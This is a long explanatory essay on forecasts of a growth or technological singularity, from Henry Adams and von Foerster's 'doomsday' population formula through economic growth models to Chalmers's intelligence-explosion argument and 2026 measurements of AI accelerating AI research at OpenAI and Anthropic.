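Henry Adams, the historian who extrapolated from coal, may have made the earliest calculation to end in a date. He set it out in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909 and published after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). The chemist Josiah Willard Gibbs had worked out rules for how substances exist as solids, liquids and gases. Adams proposed that human thought also passes through phases, with sudden changes between them like water turning to steam.

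He dated the start of the Mechanical Phase to about 1600, the time of Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and supposed that it ended in 1900. By then, he wrote, physics had become unintelligible to people who could have followed Darwin. He calculated the lengths of the other phases using a law of squares, borrowed loosely from electricity, in which each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. Since the Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, the Religious Phase before it must have lasted 90,000. The Electric Phase would last about 17 and a half years, until 1917. An Ethereal Phase of about four years would follow and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

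Adams also considered what would happen if the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, or 400 in all. The next phase would then last 20 years, the square root of 400, and the one after it about 4.5 years, the square root of 20, which moves the end to about 2025. Fisher and Severini connect this date with his phrase "a straight line to infinity", but in the essay Adams uses the phrase to describe the twentieth century as a whole.

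The phase lengths Adams calculated depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the Electric Phase would last 60 months, or five years. Calculated in centuries, it would last 173 years. The rule also does not lead to infinity by any date. Adams got an end date because he stopped at the fourth phase. Repeated square roots of a number above 1 approach 1, so if the phases were counted in years, later ones would each last about a year, forever.

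Critics have judged the essay harshly. According to Shaddox, in *Adams's Quest for the Unity of Knowledge*, some believe that Adams never meant it seriously. Adams wrote that if his arrangement did not fit the facts, the physicist should try another. He also allowed for different endings. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, as the philosopher John Stuart Mill had foreseen for the economy, or people might gain control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale".

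### The population formula of 1960

Half a century later, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, produced a formula that fitted real data. Their paper, *Doomsday*, began with the usual assumption in biology that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population follows an S-curve. The researchers suggested that humans might be different because people communicate and can form coalitions against nature. A larger coalition may be more effective, in which case the growth rate would rise with population.

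To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve that fitted them best. With t as the calendar year, they obtained

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

This solves the general equation with φ at about 2.01. The curve typically differed from the data by 7 per cent. They called the date at which N becomes infinite "doomsday" and put it at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. They joked that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. Our great-great-grandchildren, they wrote, will not starve but "will be squeezed to death".

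The formula implies that population doubles in about half of the time left before doomsday. Actual growth roughly matched this until 1975. According to The Spectator Australia's *Should we fear falling birth rates more than over-population?* (2026), world population doubled from one billion to two between 1800 and 1930, and from two to four between 1930 and 1975. These doublings took 130 and 45 years, compared with the formula's 114 and 49. The next doubling should have taken 26 years and ended in 2001, but it took 47, and world population reached eight billion in November 2022.

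The actual figures in the next table are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth from the formula (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4 | 1.0 |

Sources differ on when the formula failed. Sandberg puts the break at 1970. The historian Alan MacEachern put it at about 1993 in an interview with Newsweek (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that population was ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The dates differ because the growth rate departed from the formula well before the total fell behind it. In the late 1960s population was growing by about 2.1 per cent a year, faster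 than the formula's 1.7 per cent, and this put the total ahead. The growth rate then started to fall, although the formula required it to keep rising, and the lead took about twenty years to disappear. The pattern of growth had therefore changed by the early 1970s, but the totals alone would have made the formula seem accurate into the 1990s.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Researchers still argue about the deeper cause. Bradshaw et al. (2026) argue that the decline in the growth rate since 1960 is evidence that humanity has exceeded the number of people the planet can support. Phillip Haubrock disputes this, and the two sides also disagree about the demographic transition, the move from large families to small ones that usually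 accompanies economic development.

The formula would have failed anyway, because from 2002 onwards it requires growth of more than 4 per cent a year, which few national populations have ever achieved from births alone. Sergey Kapitza, a Russian physicist, built this biological limit into a similar model. Sandberg reports that the population in Kapitza's model no longer becomes infinite, and its growth peaks around 2000 instead.

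The fit to the distant past is also less secure than a 7 per cent error suggests. For the year 1 the formula gives about 95 million people, while later reconstructions range from about 170 million to 300 million or more. Extended further back, the formula dates the first human to about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and his colleagues did that calculation for fun, and explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back.

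They probably did not take the exact day seriously either. It was von Foerster's birthday, and Cohen calls the choice a joke. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that the paper's purpose was to show that extrapolating from a fixed model is hopeless when people can adapt. Von Foerster's paper does end by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by keeping families to just over two children. But it calls such a mechanism extraordinarily difficult to establish, and suggests taxes and legislation. Birth rates then fell in most countries without such deliberate control, though China and a few others did use coercion.

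### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster explained the rising growth rate only vaguely, saying that larger coalitions do better against nature. The economist Michael Kremer offered a more exact explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, new technology allows the same land to feed more people, and population grows until income per person is back at subsistence level. Each person also has some small chance of inventing something that everyone can use, so twice as many people make technology improve twice as fast.

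In the version that Sandberg sets out, A is technology, L is population and Y is output. The equations are

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1 − α)

A′ = BLA

where Y₀, α and B are constants, with α between 0 and 1. Because output per person stays fixed at subsistence, the first equation ties the growth rate of population to the growth rate of technology: it is (1 − α)/α times as high. The second says that technology grows at the rate BL. Putting them together gives

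L′ = [B(1 − α)/α]L²

This is the general equation with φ equal to 2, almost exactly the exponent von Foerster had found in the data. Suppose α is one half, so that a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 1 per cent more people. Suppose also that 100 million people improve technology by 0.05 per cent a year. Population then also grows by 0.05 per cent a year. Once population reaches a billion, technology and population both grow by 0.5 per cent a year.

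Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population for most of that time. This evidence is weaker than the long span suggests, because the early figures are educated guesses and most of the acceleration comes from a few recent centuries. For a more independent test, he compared five regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age: the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before. This order matches the prediction, but five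 regions are a small sample, and they differed in much besides size.

The assumption that better technology leads to more people is the model's weak point in modern times. After about 1970, technology kept improving while population growth slowed. Kremer allowed for this by assuming that people have fewer children once they become rich enough, but that also breaks the loop between population and technology that led to infinite growth. For the loop to continue, something other than the number of people has to drive invention.

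According to Sandberg's summary, Heylighen argues in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* that parents now have fewer children but invest more in each, so further progress depends more on knowledge and less on the number of people. Heylighen expects the internet to develop into a "global brain", and an extrapolation of his growth model puts the singularity around 2040. Machinery might also do some of the research that people do now. Sandberg describes an extension of Kremer's model in which research uses capital as well as people. If past knowledge and capital together contribute strongly enough to new discoveries, output can become infinite even with a constant population. AI that can do research is the obvious candidate for such capital.

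### Steps or a smooth curve

Fitting a hyperbolic curve to long-run growth means assuming that one process has been at work throughout. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, written in the late 1990s, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, instead fitted a small number of exponentials to estimates of world output over the past two million years. The best fit used three, which seem to correspond to hunting, farming and industry.

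| Era | Doubling time (years) | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 | |
| Farming | 909 | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 | 144 times |

In Hanson's model, the economy of each era grew at a nearly steady rate for a very long time, then jumped to a rate more than a hundred times as high when new technology changed how the economy worked. Hanson also tried a hyperbolic curve, which fitted worse. His model never gives an infinite value, but it does allow another jump. If that jump were as large as either of the last two, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the jump should come during the twenty-first century.

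Hanson's doubling time of 6.3 years for the industrial era implies growth of almost 12 per cent a year. China has grown faster than that in its best years, but the world as a whole never has. In Hanson's preferred model the eras blend into each other, so 6.3 years is the pace the fitted curve was heading towards. World growth has slowed since the 1960s, which suggests that the era's true doubling time is nearer to 20 years. The growth rate would still have risen in steps, but the last step would be smaller.

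It is hard to tell from old data whether growth came in steps or followed a smooth curve. The two readings differ mainly over the centuries within the farming era, when growth should gradually speed up under a hyperbola but not under Hanson's model. Estimates of world output for those centuries come mostly from multiplying guesses about population by guesses about income. The recent slowdown contradicts a smooth hyperbola but fits Hanson's model, in which growth is steady between jumps. However, Hanson has only two jumps to go on, which is little evidence for predicting when a third will come.

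### World output since 1960

David Roodman returned to the smooth curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation. He used estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and added random shocks to an equation much like the general one. A lucky or unlucky century then affects everything that follows, as it would in real history, and the model gives a range of possible dates instead of one. The median date for infinite output was 2047. The model can also be used to measure how surprising each period's growth was, given the earlier data. Growth was faster than expected in the nineteenth century and slower in the last few decades.

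Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable over long periods than steady growth in rich countries suggests. He did not conclude that output will become infinite. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the explosive growth could turn into a collapse.

If world output were on course to become infinite in 2047, it would now be growing by about 5 per cent a year with φ at 2, or by about 9.5 per cent with φ at 1.5. According to World Bank figures, growth slowed from roughly 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2010s. International Monetary Fund estimates for 2024 and 2025 are a little over 3 per cent. With φ at 2, growth of 5 per cent in 1965 implied that output would become infinite in 1985, while growth of 3 per cent today implies a date of about 2060. If growth stays at 3 per cent, that date will always be 33 years away.

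The economist William Nordhaus looked for more specific signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He asked whether cheap computing could speed up growth in the rest of the economy. This depends on how easily computing can replace other goods and inputs. If it replaces them easily, firms and households will spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and eventually the whole economy will grow about as fast as computing does. If they still need labour, land and materials in much the same proportions, computing's share of spending will shrink as it gets cheaper, and the slow-growing inputs will limit overall growth.

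Nordhaus therefore checked whether productivity growth was rising, whether capital was taking a larger share of income, and whether information was becoming a larger part of capital and consumption. Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share of income was rising, as the hypothesis requires, but too slowly for a Singularity to be near. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, objects that Nordhaus did not distinguish growth that becomes infinite at a finite date from growth that only accelerates. The distinction matters little for a negative result, because productivity growth would have to rise in either case.

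Nordhaus wrote before the AI boom. If AI has since started the feedback that these models depend on, measured productivity growth should keep rising. A burst of spending on data centres could raise output for a while without that feedback.

The growth figures are good evidence that the world economy is not already on a hyperbolic path. They are weaker evidence on whether a new feedback could start one. In the worked example with φ at 1.5, growth was only 4 per cent a year at the halfway point, and no one could have told from that number alone that it would run to infinity.

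### What to make of an infinite value

Nobody in this debate expects an infinite population or an infinite economy. They disagree about what it means when a model contains one.

Many economists take growth to infinity by a fixed date as proof that the model is wrong. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen made the argument explicit in 2007. Following the growth theorist Robert Solow, they ruled out any equation that gives infinite knowledge in finite time. They also ruled out any equation in which knowledge starts from zero at some past date, which happens when φ is below 1. In the worked example with φ at 0.5, X was zero a hundred years before the start. Only φ equal to 1 passes both tests, so they concluded that knowledge must grow exponentially.

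Sandberg finds the Hakenes and Irmen test unconvincing because it assumes that a simple equation has to hold for all time. Physicists keep the theory of gravity even though it gives infinite values at certain points, and conclude that it stops applying somewhere before those points. A growth model should likewise be judged by how well it fits the past and present. It is also odd to settle the exact value of an exponent without any data. If a quantity grew with φ at 1.5 for a thousand years and then slowed down, the test would reject the correct description of those thousand years.

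On the other reading, the infinite date is a warning that something will change before it arrives. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who study sudden breaks in physical and financial systems, fitted curves of this kind to world population, output and stock prices in 2001 and found a common date of about 2052. They wrote that such singularities "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition". Kendiukhov defends the use of infinite values on similar grounds. One practical advantage is that the date hardly depends on how much growth counts as a transformation. In the worked example with φ at 1.5, X reaches 100 in year 90 and 10,000 in year 99. With exponential growth at the same g, it would reach those levels in years 230 and 461.

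A model of cities by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues (2007), which Sandberg also reviews, gives a more concrete idea of what the change might be. In the model, wealth and innovation rise faster than a city's population, so growth heads for infinity by a fixed date. The researchers expect resources to run short first, after which the city shrinks unless some innovation lifts the limit. Such an innovation starts a new round of growth from a larger size, so the next crisis comes sooner. To avoid collapse, people would have to produce major innovations at ever shorter intervals, and eventually the pace of innovation would itself have to reach infinity by a fixed date.

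World population is the one case in which a well-known date has passed. Growth did change before the date, as Johansen and Sornette's reading requires, but the change began more than fifty years earlier and was a gradual slowdown caused mostly by couples having fewer children. François Meyer and Jacques Vallée, who found hyperbolic growth in many technologies in 1975, had expected such growth to end in either "soft regulation" or catastrophe, and for population it ended in soft regulation. The formula did not indicate which would happen, or when. If any outcome from collapse to a gradual levelling-off counts as the predicted transition, the prediction can hardly fail, and a forecaster who relies on it needs separate evidence about what will change and in which direction.

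## Intelligence that improves intelligence

In Kremer's model, the loop between people and ideas broke when richer families chose to have fewer children. Good and Vinge proposed a loop that does not depend on the number of people, in which technology improves intelligence and the improved intelligence develops the next technology. Their argument depends on one invention, a machine that can do the work of its own designers, and on some assumptions about what that machine could do next. It does not require a past trend to continue.

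### From one machine to the next

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out a step. A machine could be a better designer than any human and still be unable to design anything better than itself.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that a machine better than humans at designing machines could design one better than itself. If humans designed the first such machine, its design is within human ability, so a better designer could improve on it. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

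Good's argument works only if "humans" means the same thing throughout. He compares the machine with any one person, however clever, but building a modern AI system takes a large organisation. A machine that outclassed the best engineer might still be a worse designer than the whole profession. In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, treated these as separate milestones, with a machine about as capable as a person coming before one about as capable as the entire community of computer scientists. Running many copies of the first machine might match the whole community, if copies can divide up the work as well as people do.

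Vinge used a comparison with evolution to argue that progress would speed up sharply. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can try out ideas in their heads, which Vinge says lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that machines able to run these trials even faster would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left other animals. The comparison gives a reason to expect acceleration but no way to estimate how much.

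Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence differ in how quickly they could be used to improve intelligence further. He expected computer networks and human-computer interfaces, which he called "intelligence amplification", to be easier than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. In 1993 he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for mixed teams of people and computers, and direct connections to the nerves, which would help stroke patients even at 100 bits per second. He also thought the internet might reach the Singularity first.

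Chalmers's fourth route, biological enhancement, has the slowest feedback. A child with an improved brain would need about twenty years to grow up before designing anything, whereas engineers can copy a better program and put it to work on its successor the same day. Chalmers expects the speed and structure of living brains to limit any system that still relies on them, so he treats enhancement as at most the first stage of an intelligence explosion. Most later debate has been about AI.

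### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers divides the path to superintelligence into steps and defends each one separately. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
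2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage, a lack of interest, or a ban.

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher, heard Chalmers present the argument and criticized it in a piece for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology. He complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++ and had attached the same exception for defeaters to every line. The 2010 paper partly addresses both complaints. It defines the terms, though only by comparison with humans and mice, and it restricts what can count as a defeater. If machines turned out to be unable to design better machines, that would refute the argument rather than count as a defeater.

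Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have it, should produce such intelligence faster. Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain would lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that produced superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it understood them. He thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

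The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods of producing intelligence, such as having children or copying a brain, are hard to extend. A more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer. Chalmers thinks machine learning is different, since engineers could probably soon improve the learning algorithm. Walsh objects that being good at a task is not the same as being good at improving the way one learns tasks. People find it far easier to learn chess than to become better learners in general, and deep learning systems had become better at recognising speech without improving deep learning. This was a fair description in 2016, but it is less so now that AI agents write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them, although people still choose most of the research directions.

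Walsh also doubts that human intelligence marks a special threshold. Human intelligence covers a range, and nobody has shown that designers in that range are good enough to start a runaway process. Chalmers accepts that the loop could start below human level if a less intelligent system was good at improving itself. The relevant threshold is therefore ability at AI research, and a machine might cross it while remaining worse than people at many other things.

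### How much each generation adds

The argument depends most on its third premise. Chalmers supports it with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. He considers this the most promising point for an opponent to attack, and gives an example in which a 10 per cent gain leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

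The table compares these cases with one in between, where the gain falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter of the original 10 per cent. All start at 1.

| Gain per generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.33 | 1.56 | No limit, but doubling takes over 600 generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never exceeds 1.22 |

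Walsh likewise argues that, in the last case, a system could improve itself infinitely many times and still end up only slightly better. Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. He suggests that Alan Turing's brain was not vastly different from an average one, yet Turing's designs led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to nothing important. The example is weaker than it looks, because Turing was working when the basic ideas of computing had yet to be discovered, and equally able people who have worked on computers since could not invent the computer again.

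Chalmers also restates the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. This version needs only an ability that helps create more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others people care about. Programming ability might then grow explosively while the ability to make peace, or to judge which scientific questions are worth asking, improved only a little. This version is easier to test because programming skill is much easier to measure than intelligence.

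Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines themselves, will choose not to continue. Vinge thought competition would defeat any ban, because a country that held back would only ensure that someone else got there first. On a much smaller scale, OpenAI tightened security around its most advanced model, Astra, on 7 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. The restriction mostly moved work elsewhere within the company, though restricting all models might have had a different effect.

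### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a human one that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through about 19,000 years in a week. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, which speed alone does not produce. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight. Walsh remarks that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess, and uses this as an objection to the Singularity.

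Walsh's example of a faster-thinking dog is a poor guide to what would happen if a human-level mind ran faster. Human scientists can already design computers and AI systems, and with thousands of extra years of work they would probably achieve a great deal, including designing better kinds of mind. Walsh's point that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training is harder to answer. A faster mind could read a library quickly, but it would still have to wait for the results of a crop trial or a ten-year study of a disease.

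Chalmers accordingly separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines only become faster. Either could happen without the other. He quotes a version of the speed argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading writer on the dangers of AI, published in 1996. Suppose that researchers need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year by an outside clock, then six months, then three. The total is

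2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the researchers run 1,024 times as fast as they did at the start, and about a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty doublings, two minutes remain, and the researchers have one minute to design, manufacture and install the next generation of chips.

No factory could do that, and Chalmers agrees that the laws of physics would end the series. A fixed delay would change the pattern much earlier. The last column of the table assumes that the original two years consist of 18 months of thinking and six months of factory work, and that the factory work never gets faster.

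| Doubling | Years, if everything speeds up | Years, if six months of factory work stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 4th | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10th | 0.004 | 0.503 |
| Total for ten | 3.996 | 8 |

With the delay, computers end up doubling in speed every six months. That is four times the original pace and would be extraordinary, but the growth is still exponential and never becomes infinite. Max More, a philosopher, founded the Extropian movement, which promoted technology as a way past human limits. In the 1998 symposium on Vinge's paper, he made the general objection that superintelligent machines would still have to wait for experiments, manufacturing, and slower human partners and institutions. He was right that such delays limit how fast the loop can run, but they don't prevent a large acceleration.

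Solomonoff's 1985 model adds researchers instead of speeding them up. Let C be the size of the research community, counting people and machines, with the original human community as 1. Let p be the amount of machine research capacity that a unit of money buys, and R the money spent on it each year. The model says, in outline, that

p′/p = kC

C′ = Rp

where k is a constant and the prime marks the change per year. The first equation says that a larger community makes machine researchers cheaper at a faster rate. The second says that each year's spending adds more of them to the community. Since each quantity speeds up the other, both reach infinity at a finite date, even though spending never rises.

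The date depends only weakly on spending. The following figures are based on the assumption that human researchers, working alone, would halve the price of machine research capacity every two years.

| Machine researchers bought in a year at the starting price | Years until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|
| As many as the human community | 3.0 |
| A tenth as many | 6.9 |
| A hundredth as many | 12.5 |
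| A thousandth as many | 18.9 |

Cutting the budget by a factor of a thousand delays the date by only 16 years, because the price keeps falling until the smaller budget buys as much as the larger one did at the start. The result depends on k staying constant, meaning that a community of a given size always achieves the same percentage improvement, however much it has already discovered.

### Whether improvements get harder

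Robin Hanson, who proposed the model of growth in steps described earlier, questioned that kind of assumption in the same 1998 symposium. Designers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so the remaining problems are harder by the time the designer is more intelligent. Progress accelerates only if the designer's ability rises faster than the difficulty. Walsh cites a similar idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, a "complexity brake" that slows science as it needs ever more specialised knowledge.

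*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, contains the best-known measurements of research productivity, which is the rate of improvement in a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. To keep chips improving at the pace of Moore's law, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

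Whether a loop speeds up or fades depends on how much the technology improves during each halving, not on the halving time, so these figures do not settle the matter in Hanson's favour, although they appear to. Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible growth assumptions, and that Chalmers's defence fails to rescue them.

In the US economy, technology as economists measure it improves by roughly a quarter in 13 years, but research effort has to double in that time to keep progress steady. If effort grew only in proportion to technology, progress would fade. For chips, research productivity halved about every ten years, so doubling the effort was enough to keep progress steady, while the number of transistors on a chip rose about 32-fold. Human engineers did the research, so effort did not grow in proportion to the chips. If chips could have done the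 research, and factories had kept up, progress would have accelerated sharply.

The question for AI is therefore where its software falls between these two cases. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They assume that AI does all AI research and that the supply of chips is fixed, so progress can come only from better algorithms. Their answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. By the same measure, r was about 5 for chips and about a third for the US economy. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

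The table shows how long ten doublings of software efficiency would take if the first took six months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

Forethought's central estimate of r is about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. The estimate is based on past improvements in algorithms, but researchers' computing power was growing at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the progress was due to their effort. In a later paper for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance that such a loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These percentages reflect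 the researchers' judgements about uncertain inputs, and are useful mainly for showing that an r slightly above 1 does not imply a sudden leap.

### AI in AI research

By 2026 AI systems were doing some of the work of improving AI, and the companies involved had begun to publish figures on it. In September OpenAI reported that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of their own. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, although the company's computing power had grown too. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

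OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents succeed without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

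These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and OpenAI warns that the choice may have changed between March and October. If researchers learned which tasks suit an agent, the rates would rise even without better agents, whereas the rates would understate any improvement if researchers began handing over more ambitious tasks. Differences between tasks also affect the loop because, as OpenAI noted in September, the work that is hardest to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' effort and becomes the bottleneck.

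A study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a bottleneck of this kind. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent. This would happen if coding were a little over a third of the work behind a release and the rest took as long as before, or if programmers wrote more code for each release. A contributor to the discussion of Thomas Kwa's model of research at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, argues that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code needs its share of that work, even instant coding could at most double their output. The study covers software in general, and the balance may be different in AI research, where the product is largely code and training runs.

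The most direct evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Between August and October 2026 its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the comparison is with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

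This measures results as well as activity, so it is stronger evidence than counts of code or agent hours. The estimate is still imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

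Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company would meet it if progress were twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI were plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She adds that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

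Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the question of whether the speedup will compound into three links. Better models have to provide more research labour, the extra labour has to produce more effective research, and the research has to produce better models. He now considers the first link much stronger than he used to, and the third somewhat stronger, but his view of the second has changed little. A doubling of the pace rules out the most severe version of More's objection, in which a shortage of computing power for experiments would already have cancelled the benefit of extra labour. But the shortage could still take effect later, and some algorithms may show their value only in ever larger training runs, which better software alone cannot make possible.

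Another METR study suggests that the abilities in the loop are not all improving at the same rate. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on longer and more open-ended tasks than METR had used before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, but not so easily where it takes months to find out whether a choice was good.

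Chalmers allowed for this pattern, in which programming advances much faster than other abilities. It could slow the loop, since somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running. The loop could still continue if agents can run so many experiments that poor choices matter little, but that strategy uses a great deal of computing power, which Davidson expects to run short.

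## Why the future beyond the Singularity is said to be incomprehensible

Good declined to guess how machines designed by other machines would work. Vinge argued that people could not know what would follow the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He came to this view partly through writing fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to stay within what science allows, so they work out what a technology could do before they build a story on it. In 1993 Vinge wrote that these writers had once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now felt "an opaque wall across the future". Their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future. Even an empire covering a few planets seemed to belong to the time after humans.

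The difficulty lies mainly with the characters. An author can describe a faster spaceship without knowing how to build one, but must think of a brilliant idea before giving it to a character. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said that once the creative impetus no longer came from people, what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". He avoided the problem in some of his stories by setting them in a "Slow Zone", where, he explains, technology levels off after a few hundred years and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams".

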